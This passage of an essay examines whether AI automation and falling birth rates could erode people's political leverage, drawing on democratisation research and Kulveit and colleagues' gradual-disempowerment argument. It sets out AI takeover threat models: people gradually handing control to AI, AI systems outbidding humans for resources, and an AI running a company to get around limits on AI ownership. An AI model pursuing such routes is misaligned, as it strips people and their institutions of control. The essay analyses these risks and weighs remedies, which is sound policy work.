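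Treisman is the main critic of Acemoglu and Robinson's account, in which an elite shares power to make its promises believable. In *Democracy by mistake* (2020), Treisman reviewed 270 moves towards democracy since 1800 and judged that only about 5% fitted this account, while in about 74% rulers had made mistakes that weakened them, such as calling a referendum they then lost. The political scientist David Art, whom Treisman cites, looked for evidence that fear of revolution was behind 16 Western reforms and found significant evidence in only two.

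The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences replies that many of the decisions Treisman counts as mistakes look foolish only in hindsight. In about half the cases, a new elite had replaced the old one before the transition, and Treisman's method can't show why the newcomers chose democracy.

Whether rulers gave way deliberately matters less for the leverage of ordinary people. Treisman also found that popular protest came before at least three quarters of the transitions, and a blunder usually brings down a ruler only if someone can exploit it. The most common mistake, in about a quarter of cases, was to alienate the army or security services, which a ruler with automated forces could do and survive.

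### War, taxes and votes

Rulers also had to bargain with people when they needed money and soldiers. Charles Tilly's *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) traces much of European politics to war. Armies were expensive, so rulers raised taxes. People resisted, and rulers often found it cheaper to grant them rights or a say in spending than to collect every payment by force. Charles I of England ruled without Parliament for eleven years. With a large income of his own he could have continued, but in 1640 he had to recall it because he needed its consent to new taxes for a war with Scotland.

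Tilly didn't claim that war always had this result. Where there was plenty of trade, rulers could bargain with merchants for loans and taxes. Where there were few towns, as in Russia, they relied more on forcing peasants to serve. The sociologist Miguel Centeno found that Latin American governments in the nineteenth century paid for their wars largely with foreign loans and customs duties, and so had less need to bargain with their populations. A government that can borrow against future AI profits might be in a similar position.

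Mass armies gave poorer men a further claim on the state. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage compared taxes in 20 countries over two centuries. Countries that mobilised large armies for the First World War raised taxes on the rich far more than those that stayed out. Britain's top income tax rate rose from about 8% to over 50%, and America's from 7% to 77%. Scheve and Stasavage attribute this to arguments that it was fair for a state that conscripted poor men to tax the rich more heavily.

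They found that extending the vote had no such consistent effect. This fits poorly with Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that people want the vote in order to tax the rich. But governments in a total war also need money from anyone who has it, and the First World War overlapped with the Russian Revolution, which frightened elites across Europe. These explanations for taxing the rich are hard to separate for 1917 to 1919.

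The evidence that military service won people the vote is weaker. Italy gave most men the vote in 1912, while its conscripts were fighting in Libya, and Britain gave it to nearly all men in 1918. Aidt and Jensen found some evidence that war led to electoral reform, but in Treisman's sample the wish to motivate soldiers explains only about 5% of transitions. Treisman also cites a study of 38 cases in which democratisation followed a war. The war seemed to have caused the reforms in just five. More often, losing a war discredited the rulers or let the victors impose new institutions.

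Scheve and Stasavage, with Massimiliano Onorato, argue that railways made mass armies possible by allowing states to move and supply millions of soldiers, and that guided weapons later made such armies less useful. If they are right, the military need for ordinary men began to decline decades before modern AI.

### When revenue does not come from work

A rentier state, which lives mainly on income from resources or capital, shows what can happen when a government doesn't depend on taxing its people's work. Huang (2012) argues in *The coevolution of economic and political development from monarchy to democracy* that power has tended to go to those who control the main source of wealth. A monarch could seize and hold land. It was harder to take the know-how of factory owners, and later the skills of workers, by force, so rulers had to share power with them. Oil can be seized and held like land.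 Data centres could be too, since a government can seize a few large buildings more easily than the skills of millions of people, though it would also need the software and chips to keep them useful.

In a 2001 paper covering 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, the political scientist Michael Ross tested whether oil hinders democracy. He compared each country's reliance on oil exports with its democracy score five years later, adjusting for income, religion and how democratic the country had been at the start. Countries that relied more on oil were less democratic, even outside the Middle East. He suggested that oil money let governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for strong security forces.

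Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in 2011. Saudi Arabia was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there, so researchers who compare countries may blame oil for a form of government that came before it. Haber and Menaldo instead tracked countries over time, using data from as far back as 1800, to test whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They also compared resource-rich countries with resource-poor neighbours to estimate what would have happened without the oil and minerals. They found no harm to democracy, and in some tests resources seemed to help it.

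Following a country over time is the better way to account for lasting differences between countries, but the share of oil profits that governments received changed during the period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised their oil industries. When Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data in 2014, they found that oil had made transitions to democracy less likely since about 1980, but not before. This fits the theory, because oil can free rulers from relying on taxpayers only if the rulers receive the money. However, the result comes from a few decades in which many oil states were in one region.

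When Norway found oil in 1969, it had elected its parliament for over 150 years, and all adults had been able to vote since 1913. It has remained one of the most democratic countries in the world. Its government saves the oil revenue in a fund and spends only a small part of the fund each year. That pays for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the budget, so the state still depends heavily on people who work and pay tax. Norway shows that strong institutions can handle a windfall, but not whether they would survive without taxpayers.

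The evidence that oil helps existing autocrats stay in power is stronger than the evidence that it turns established democracies into dictatorships. Qatar's well-paid citizens have little say in government, and the migrants who do nearly all the work there have even less. Employers can replace migrant workers and the state can deport them, so doing essential work doesn't by itself bring political leverage.

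### What numbers and age add

People's votes count whether or not they work. A majority can still decide an election if the population halves, so falling births needn't weaken voters as a group. But a smaller population is cheaper for a ruler to keep content. A government with $100 billion to hand out could pay 50 million people $2,000 each, or 5 million people $20,000 each. A smaller population also takes fewer police to control.

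South Korea's armed forces shrank by about 20% between 2019 and 2025, to 450,000, as the number of 20-year-old men fell. Conscripts can't demand better pay by threatening to resign, but they can vote, and candidates courted young men by promising to raise conscripts' pay. A conscript sergeant's monthly pay rose about sevenfold between 2017 and 2025, to 1.5 million won (roughly $1,000). The shortage of recruits may have helped raise pay, but it also gives the army a reason to buy drones and robots.

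An older country has fewer likely rebels as well as fewer soldiers. The political scientist Henrik Urdal found that armed conflict is more common where young people make up a large share of adults. The demographer Richard Cincotta found that countries with older populations are more likely to become stable democracies, perhaps because people who don't fear violence feel less need for a strong ruler. Ageing may therefore make revolt less likely without weakening democracy, at least in countries where rulers still need workers and taxpayers.

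Low fertility gives older people more influence in elections. If everyone can vote from 20 and lives to 80, people over 60 make up a third of the electorate when births are steady. If fertility stays at 1.4 children per woman, their share eventually rises to 43%, while people under 40 make up only 25%. Older people also tend to vote more. If turnout is 75% among the over-60s, 65% among people aged 40 to 60 and 50% among those under 40, the over-60s cast almost half of all votes.

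Many older voters live on pensions, which gives them a strong interest in taxing whatever produces income, whether people or machines. Those taxes could help younger people without jobs, who would also depend on transfers. But the two groups might compete for the same money. The economist James Poterba found that American states with a larger share of elderly people spent less per child on schools.

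### Can democracy outlast the need for people?

Pensioners are good evidence that people can keep political influence after they stop working. Rich democracies also stopped conscripting most of their young men without taking away their votes. The United States ended the draft in 1973, and Germany suspended conscription in 2011. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that once people have the vote, parties and trade unions form around it and will fight to keep it. Women mostly gained the vote without threatening revolution, which suggests that changing values, as well as fear of revolt, can lead states to extend it.

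The Academy points out that all 27 countries that were democracies in 1920 were also democracies in 2020, but that comparison leaves out what happened in between, including the Nazi dictatorship in Germany. The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina had been in 1975. But the state needed workers and taxpayers in every rich democracy they studied, so their finding can't show what would happen if a state didn't need them.

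People can also keep the vote while getting less from it. America's top income tax rate was 91% in the early 1960s and is 37% now. Scheve and Stasavage's theory predicts a fall after mass armies end, though competition between countries for investment and new ideas about taxation could also explain the fall.

After the American Civil War, the Constitution gave black men the vote, but once federal troops had left the South, white elites used intimidation and new state laws to take it away in practice. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904. Planters still needed black workers, but the workers lacked the force or the allies to resist.

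Taking power from voters still requires many people to cooperate. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament building, but members got inside and voted within hours to end it. When the Constitutional Court removed the president four months later, it credited the quick vote partly to citizens who had resisted and to soldiers and police who had been slow to carry out their orders. Automated forces would have carried out their orders without delay unless someone had designed them to refuse unlawful ones.

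## How births could enter gradual disempowerment

South Korean soldiers could stall the president's orders in December 2024 because he needed people to carry them out. Kulveit and colleagues argue that much of people's influence works this way. People influence institutions on purpose when they vote or boycott a company, but they also do so by being needed. A coffee company pays growers and baristas because it can't sell coffee without them, and other companies then compete for the money those workers spend.

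Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this dependence in the economy, culture and government at about the same time. This could happen without any AI system disobeying anyone. A firm whose managers check every decision would lose business to one that lets AI decide, and a government that fears its neighbours would automate its army before they do. Using one institution to correct another could also backfire. If a government taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs, those people come to rely on its payments even though it no longer depends on them.

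Kulveit and colleagues use "relative disempowerment" to describe people staying well off but controlling a shrinking part of the economy. If people's income rises from $100 to $200 while total income grows from $100 to $2,000, they are twice as rich but direct only a tenth of the spending. They could still afford large families. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is growing, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

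### Adding births to the argument

Kulveit and colleagues describe some changes that could affect births, though they offer no theory of births. They expect firms and individuals to invest less in human skills for tasks that AI seems likely to take over. They also expect governments to have less reason to develop those skills once tax revenue comes from AI profits.

Kulveit and colleagues come closest to a demographic argument in their account of culture. Beliefs that badly harm the people who hold them have tended to die out with those people. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, had several thousand members in America in the mid-nineteenth century and have only a handful today. If AI systems could keep a belief going without human believers, it could do more harm before it disappeared. They have anti-human ideologies in mind, but the same would apply to a belief that nobody should have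 children.

A fuller demographic version of the argument needs five steps:

1. AI makes workers replaceable.
2. Governments and employers then have less reason to support child-rearing and schooling.
3. With less support, people have fewer children.
4. A smaller population has less influence.
5. The loss of influence becomes hard to reverse.

If each step has an 80% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, the whole chain has a 33% chance of being right. At 60% each, the chance is 8%. But people could also lose influence for reasons unrelated to births, so a weak link between births and influence would not make them safe.

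### Replaceable workers

Training a doctor takes a decade or more, but once an AI system can do a doctor's job, running another copy takes only more computing power. Kulveit and colleagues add that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people could move to more complex work, whereas AI could do that work too.

The best objection is that people's work may always differ slightly from what machines do. In Trammell's equations, that small difference is enough for wages to rise about fiftyfold as machines multiply. But workers could be well paid and still have little power to disrupt the economy. In the same example, a strike by every worker would reduce output by 75% when machines are scarce but by only 2% when they are most plentiful.

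### Why governments have paid for children

Some historical evidence supports the idea that governments invest in children because they need workers and soldiers. *La natalité, un enjeu profondément politique* (Capuano, 2024) describes a campaign group, founded in 1896, that blamed France's defeat by Prussia in 1870 on the country's small population. The group spread this view among politicians, and President Macron was still calling for "demographic rearmament" in 2024.

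The French government also responded to the defeat by building schools. In 1881 and 1882 it made public primary education free and compulsory, and teachers told children that their first duty was to defend the country. Japan made primary schooling compulsory in 1872, when its leaders feared Western colonisation. Many parents objected, and crowds destroyed at least 2,000 schools, close to a tenth of the total. By 1910, about 98% of Japanese children were enrolled.

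Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues (2014) use these two cases in *Education and Military Rivalry* to introduce a study of 137 countries between 1830 and 2001. Countries with a military rival had modestly higher primary enrolment, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Countries with higher enrolment were also more likely to win their next war.

A nationalist government might both build schools and provoke its neighbours, which would link military threats to schooling even if the threats had no effect. Aghion and colleagues therefore also looked at rivalries between a country's neighbours and other countries, which its own government is less likely to have caused. The estimated effect on schooling was larger. The link between military threats and schooling also appears in the published version, Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues (2019).

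Payments to families have a similar history. *War and the adoption of family allowances* (Obinger and Schmitt, 2024) studies when 18 Western countries introduced them. In any given year, a country was more than six times as likely to introduce them during the Second World War or the three years after it as in other peacetime years. France, Germany and Italy had already introduced allowances in the 1930s, partly to prepare for war.

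However, most of the wartime effect came after the fighting ended, and how badly the war had hit a country made no clear difference. These findings fit concern about poor families and a future shortage of workers better than a wish for more soldiers. Obinger and Schmitt think all three motives played a part.

Governments have also kept trying to raise births even after mass armies became less important. Inter Press Service's *More Countries Want More Babies* (2015) reports that the number of countries with such policies rose from 13 to 56 in nearly 40 years. The count depends on the definition, and *Family policy from a global perspective* finds that 43 out of 195 governments both consider fertility too low and try to raise it. Governments' motives have included economic growth, pensions and health care for the elderly, as well as defence.

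Full automation would weaken the economic motives. Suppose a government spends $200,000 on a child's schooling and health care, and later collects $400,000 more in taxes from that person than it spends on them. Ignoring interest, the government gains $200,000. If automation cuts the $400,000 by more than half, the government loses money. Employers face a similar calculation when deciding whether to train juniors, and they are already hiring fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to AI.

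But governments have had other reasons to educate children. Kulveit and colleagues claim that governments built schools because they depended on their citizens, and cite research on Europe and Latin America as support. That research found that civil wars raised primary enrolment by about 11 percentage points in the long run, from around 20% beforehand, and concluded that rulers wanted schools to teach obedience. Those rulers feared an uprising more than they wanted skilled workers, and automating jobs wouldn't remove that fear as long as people could still revolt.

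Voters can also demand schools for their own children. Education Next's *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools* notes that almost all white American men could already vote when the movement for public schools took off in the 1830s. Government support for families may also outlast its original purpose. France and Israel have extended some family benefits to minorities they had excluded, and *From Pronatalism to Social Welfare?* predicts that governments will probably put less emphasis on raising births and more on welfare.

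The need for workers and soldiers helps explain why governments began to support families and schools, but it is much weaker evidence that they would end this support if the need disappeared. Rich countries still pay for pensioners, whose work they no longer need, because pensioners vote.

### Would less support mean fewer births?

Cutting family benefits would probably reduce births only slightly, as happened when Spain withdrew its baby payment. Ending free schooling could have a much larger effect, because free schooling is one of the most valuable things governments give parents. In the earlier example, a parent earning $60,000 spends $3,000 a year on each child's education and has 1.67 children on average. If the state school closed and the parent had to pay another $10,000 a year per child to replace it, the average would fall to 0.91.

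The parent would pay that much only if the schooling still seemed worthwhile. If AI had made it useless, the parent might spend nothing and have 2.22 children. The hookworm study and Galor and Weil's theory also suggest that more schooling reduces births, so the governments that made school compulsory while trying to raise the birth rate may have undermined their own efforts. If a government lost interest in both schooling and the birth rate, births might therefore rise or fall.

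### Numbers and influence

A smaller population costs a ruler less to satisfy or police, and has fewer people who can strike or protest. But people lose much more influence when machines can replace them than when their numbers fall. Suppose a one-day strike by 10 million workers costs an economy $3 billion. That cost would fall to $1.5 billion if the population halved and the same proportion went on strike, but to $30 million if the population stayed the same and machines could make up 99% of the lost output.

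*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost any meaningful influence. Conversely, low birth rates don't automatically make people weaker, as governments' responses today show. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that besides striking, rebelling or voting, people can not be around to do the work. Low birth rates leave fewer people to do the work without anyone planning it, and governments have responded by offering parents money, leave and childcare.

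If machines did the work, governments would have less reason to make such offers. A fall in births could then stop benefiting parents, even if it had done so for decades. Automation, rather than population size, would cause this change.

### Getting influence back

A population takes a long time to recover from low fertility. At a fertility rate of 1.4, the generation born after two generations of decline is 44% as large as the original. To return to the original size in another two generations, women would need to have an average of 3.15 children. Geruso and Spears found no rebound in countries where completed fertility had fallen to low levels.

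*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines permanent disempowerment as a loss of influence with no realistic way to restore it, so a loss followed by a slow recovery would not be permanent. People could restore their numbers and still have no influence if nobody needed them, or they could regain influence through new laws while their numbers kept falling.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes disempowerment worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as people noticing what was happening, forming movements and fighting over it. Jedlička also argues that technology gives people options, but they still decide whether to take them. Just expecting AI to take over could cause major conflict before any takeover happened, much as a rumour can start a run on a healthy bank.

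Governments have already shown this kind of feedback by trying to raise births after they fell. Those efforts have mostly had small effects, so noticing a trend doesn't mean people can reverse it.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, also expects conflict but thinks it could speed up the loss of freedom. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Duvenaud said that if 30% or 40% of people had unlimited time to protest, the state would collapse unless it restricted what they could do. Governments now have to let people move around freely so they can get to work, but full automation would remove that need.

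Whether conflict helps people may therefore depend on its timing. A mass movement that forms while the police and army are still human has a better chance than one that forms after they have been automated. Jedlička is right that the outcome isn't fixed, but that doesn't show people would win.

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, says it is very uncertain how likely gradual disempowerment is, partly because advanced AI might help people solve the problem. Duvenaud estimates a 70% to 80% chance that most of what he values will be destroyed by 2100, but this is a personal judgement that also covers other dangers from AI.

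### More children, smaller shares

Births might rise instead. If governments shared the profits of automation generously and paid the same amount for every child as for every adult, many people could afford larger families.

Suppose a country distributes $6 trillion a year equally among 300 million people, or $20,000 each. If each generation is 20% larger than the last, the population reaches 518 million after three generations, or about 90 years. If the total stayed at $6 trillion, each person would then receive about $11,600. If it grew by 1% a year, each would receive about $28,300. Population growth would push the payment below $20,000 only if the total grew by less than about 0.6% a year, so the danger is that its growth slows or that those who control it refuse to increase it.

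Duvenaud compares people living on payments from a fixed public fund to baby birds in a nest, where food for one means less for the others. Today, a neighbour's child can grow up to produce more than they consume. If people depended on the fund instead, each newborn would slightly reduce everyone else's payment, so people would have a financial reason to object to other families' children.

Duvenaud mentions the Amish, whose high birth rate matters little to other Americans over 50 or even 100 years. It would matter more if public payments were people's main source of income. In the earlier example, one group doubles every generation while everyone else's numbers fall by a third, so the group grows from 2% to 36% of the population in three generations. It would then receive 36% of the payments. Other voters might support lower payments for each additional child, or limits on family size.

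Governments have controlled births before. China limited most couples to one child for decades. UNFPA, the UN's population agency, says in its *State of the World Population Report 2025* that some governments now take drastic steps to persuade women to have more children. People who depended on the state for all their income would find such pressure harder to resist.

Gradual disempowerment could happen whether births fall or rise. A high birth rate could mean that people were secure and had time for their children, but it wouldn't show that they had any say over their pay.

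### A child born in 2026

A child born at the end of 2026 will turn 20 at the end of 2046. Almost everyone who will be of working age then is already alive, so any change in births that AI causes from now on will take decades to affect the workforce. The table shows what would happen to the workforce (people aged 20 to 64) if births were 20% lower from 2027 onwards and generations were otherwise the same size.

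| Year | Share of the working ages affected | Reduction in the workforce |
|---|---|---|
| 2045 | 0% | 0% |
| 2050 | 9% | 2% |
| 2060 | 31% | 6% |
| 2070 | 53% | 11% |

Barnett puts the chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years at about one in three. If that happened, workers would lose most of their leverage before the children not being born today would have started work. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, makes the far more extreme forecast of a 50% chance that people will gradually hand control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, most likely starting in the 2030s. On that timetable, today's birth rate would have almost no effect on the outcome.

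Falling birth rates can't do much harm through the labour market if automation is fast, because they wouldn't have time to matter. Slower automation would give them time, but if employers still needed people in 2070, a smaller workforce would tend to raise the remaining workers' pay and bargaining power.

Low birth rates could help cause automation even if automation had no effect on births. People who turn 20 between now and 2046 were born from 2006 onwards, when birth rates were dropping in many countries. The resulting shortage of young workers gives employers a reason to adopt AI sooner, just as ageing countries adopted robots sooner.

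Fewer births could also affect politics within a few years. Parents have a direct interest in schools and childcare, so if fewer voters had young children, governments could cut spending on both with less opposition. Some states with more elderly people spend less per child on schools, but nobody has shown that AI is strengthening this effect.

### Ownership, votes and law

Influence doesn't always depend on how many people there are, as the demographic argument assumes it does. Shareholders vote according to how many shares they own, and a court can enforce a contract for one person as well as for a million. In Korinek's model, people can live well without wages if they own the resources that machines need.

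A smaller population could even make each owner richer. If every couple has one child, that child inherits everything the parents own. When two children with equal inheritances marry, they have twice as much as either set of parents had, even if the assets haven't grown. If every couple has four children, each new couple has half as much as either set of parents had. Smaller families only increase inheritances for people whose parents own something.

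Duvenaud doubts that ownership is enough protection. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned most of the land and had the best political connections, yet they mostly missed out on the wealth that industry created. Kings who once held absolute power became figureheads. People who owned a machine economy they neither ran nor understood could end up in a similar position.

The comparison with aristocrats is better evidence that people would lose relative influence than that they would lose everything. Many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations, and Duvenaud concedes that people might keep collecting a small share of machine income for ever. But aristocrats lived under laws that other people enforced, while owners in an automated economy would need courts and security forces to protect them from whoever controlled the machines.

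Votes and laws have similar limits. Kulveit and colleagues describe a country where people still elect politicians, but AI systems draft the laws, advise on which ones to pass and carry them out. Laws could become too complex for anyone to challenge without another AI system. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise to protect jobs and then fail, because countries that slowed automation would fall behind their rivals.

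"Life can only get so bad when you're needed," Duvenaud told Wiblin. Pensioners do well without being needed, but the institutions that protect them rely on human judges, officials and soldiers. Those institutions depend much less on how many people there are. The objection that ownership, votes and law can protect people who aren't needed is therefore strong against the demographic version of the argument, but weaker against what Kulveit and colleagues claim.

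### Remedies

Raising the birth rate wouldn't restore workers' bargaining power. If machines can do the work, twice as many people would be just as easy to replace, and the extra workers would take 20 years to grow up. Other measures address different steps in the argument.

Governments could directly slow the replacement of human workers by subsidising them or by requiring people to make important decisions in courts, armies and companies. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more money such rules cost, the harder companies will try to get around them. Countries that adopted the rules alone could also lose ground to those that didn't, so Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps.

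**Taxing the use of AI.** Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax. Tokens are the small chunks of text that many AI models process, and companies often charge by the token. With a 10% tax, a company that billed a customer $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents.

Data centre operators would count the tokens, because AI companies could under-report their own figures. If the count failed, the operators would apply an average rate for that type of model, and if that failed too, auditors would examine the model from the inside. People who run models on their own computers would be harder to tax. Different models and languages also split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens.

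The tax would go to the country where people use the AI, not the one where the model runs. That could help poor countries with high birth rates and few data centres pay for schools and pensions. But the sums might be modest at first. If American consumers spent $1 trillion a year on AI services, a 10% tax would raise about $300 per person.

Irwin and colleagues would charge their token tax only to final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. A firm that replaced its accountants with AI would therefore pay no token tax, so the tax would do little to keep people in work. It would mainly protect government revenue, including the money for families and schools. It wouldn't make the government depend on its people again, especially if they were buying AI services with state payments. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax early, while they still have reasons to look after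 citizens.

They also limit the proposal to an economy in which people are still the main consumers. If AI systems came to use most resources themselves, governments would have to tax those systems' capital instead. Other objections are that the tax could slow innovation and that the countries with the leading AI companies could block it.

**Giving everyone capital.** A government could give each newborn a stake in the stock market. If it invested $50,000 per child at a 5% return after inflation, the stake would be worth about $120,000 at 18 and could pay about $6,000 a year from then on. For the stake to pay $20,000 a year, the government would have to invest about $166,000 per child. With 3.6 million births a year, that would cost the United States roughly $600 billion a year, or about 2% of its national income.

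Such a scheme would make people less dependent on each year's budget, and including newborns would mean large families didn't have to divide a fixed inheritance. It could also raise births by making children less of a financial worry. But many people would sell their shares if they could, so the scheme would probably need to let them spend the income without selling the shares. A government could still confiscate the shares, and small shareholders rarely decide what a company does.

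Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI ownership of assets, which would make it harder for AI systems to outbid people for land and energy. A ban on ownership by AI systems themselves would leave a gap, because an AI system could run a company that owned the land while its human shareholders did nothing. The rule would also have to cover who controls a company's decisions, which is harder to check than who legally owns the land.

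Constitutions could guarantee the vote, free speech and a minimum income whether or not people work. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest AI delegates that would represent each person's interests and keep pace with other AI systems. They think giving voters more direct control wouldn't be enough, because AI could also influence what voters want.

These protections would be easiest to pass while governments still need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. They would also have to bind the automated police and armies that replaced human ones.
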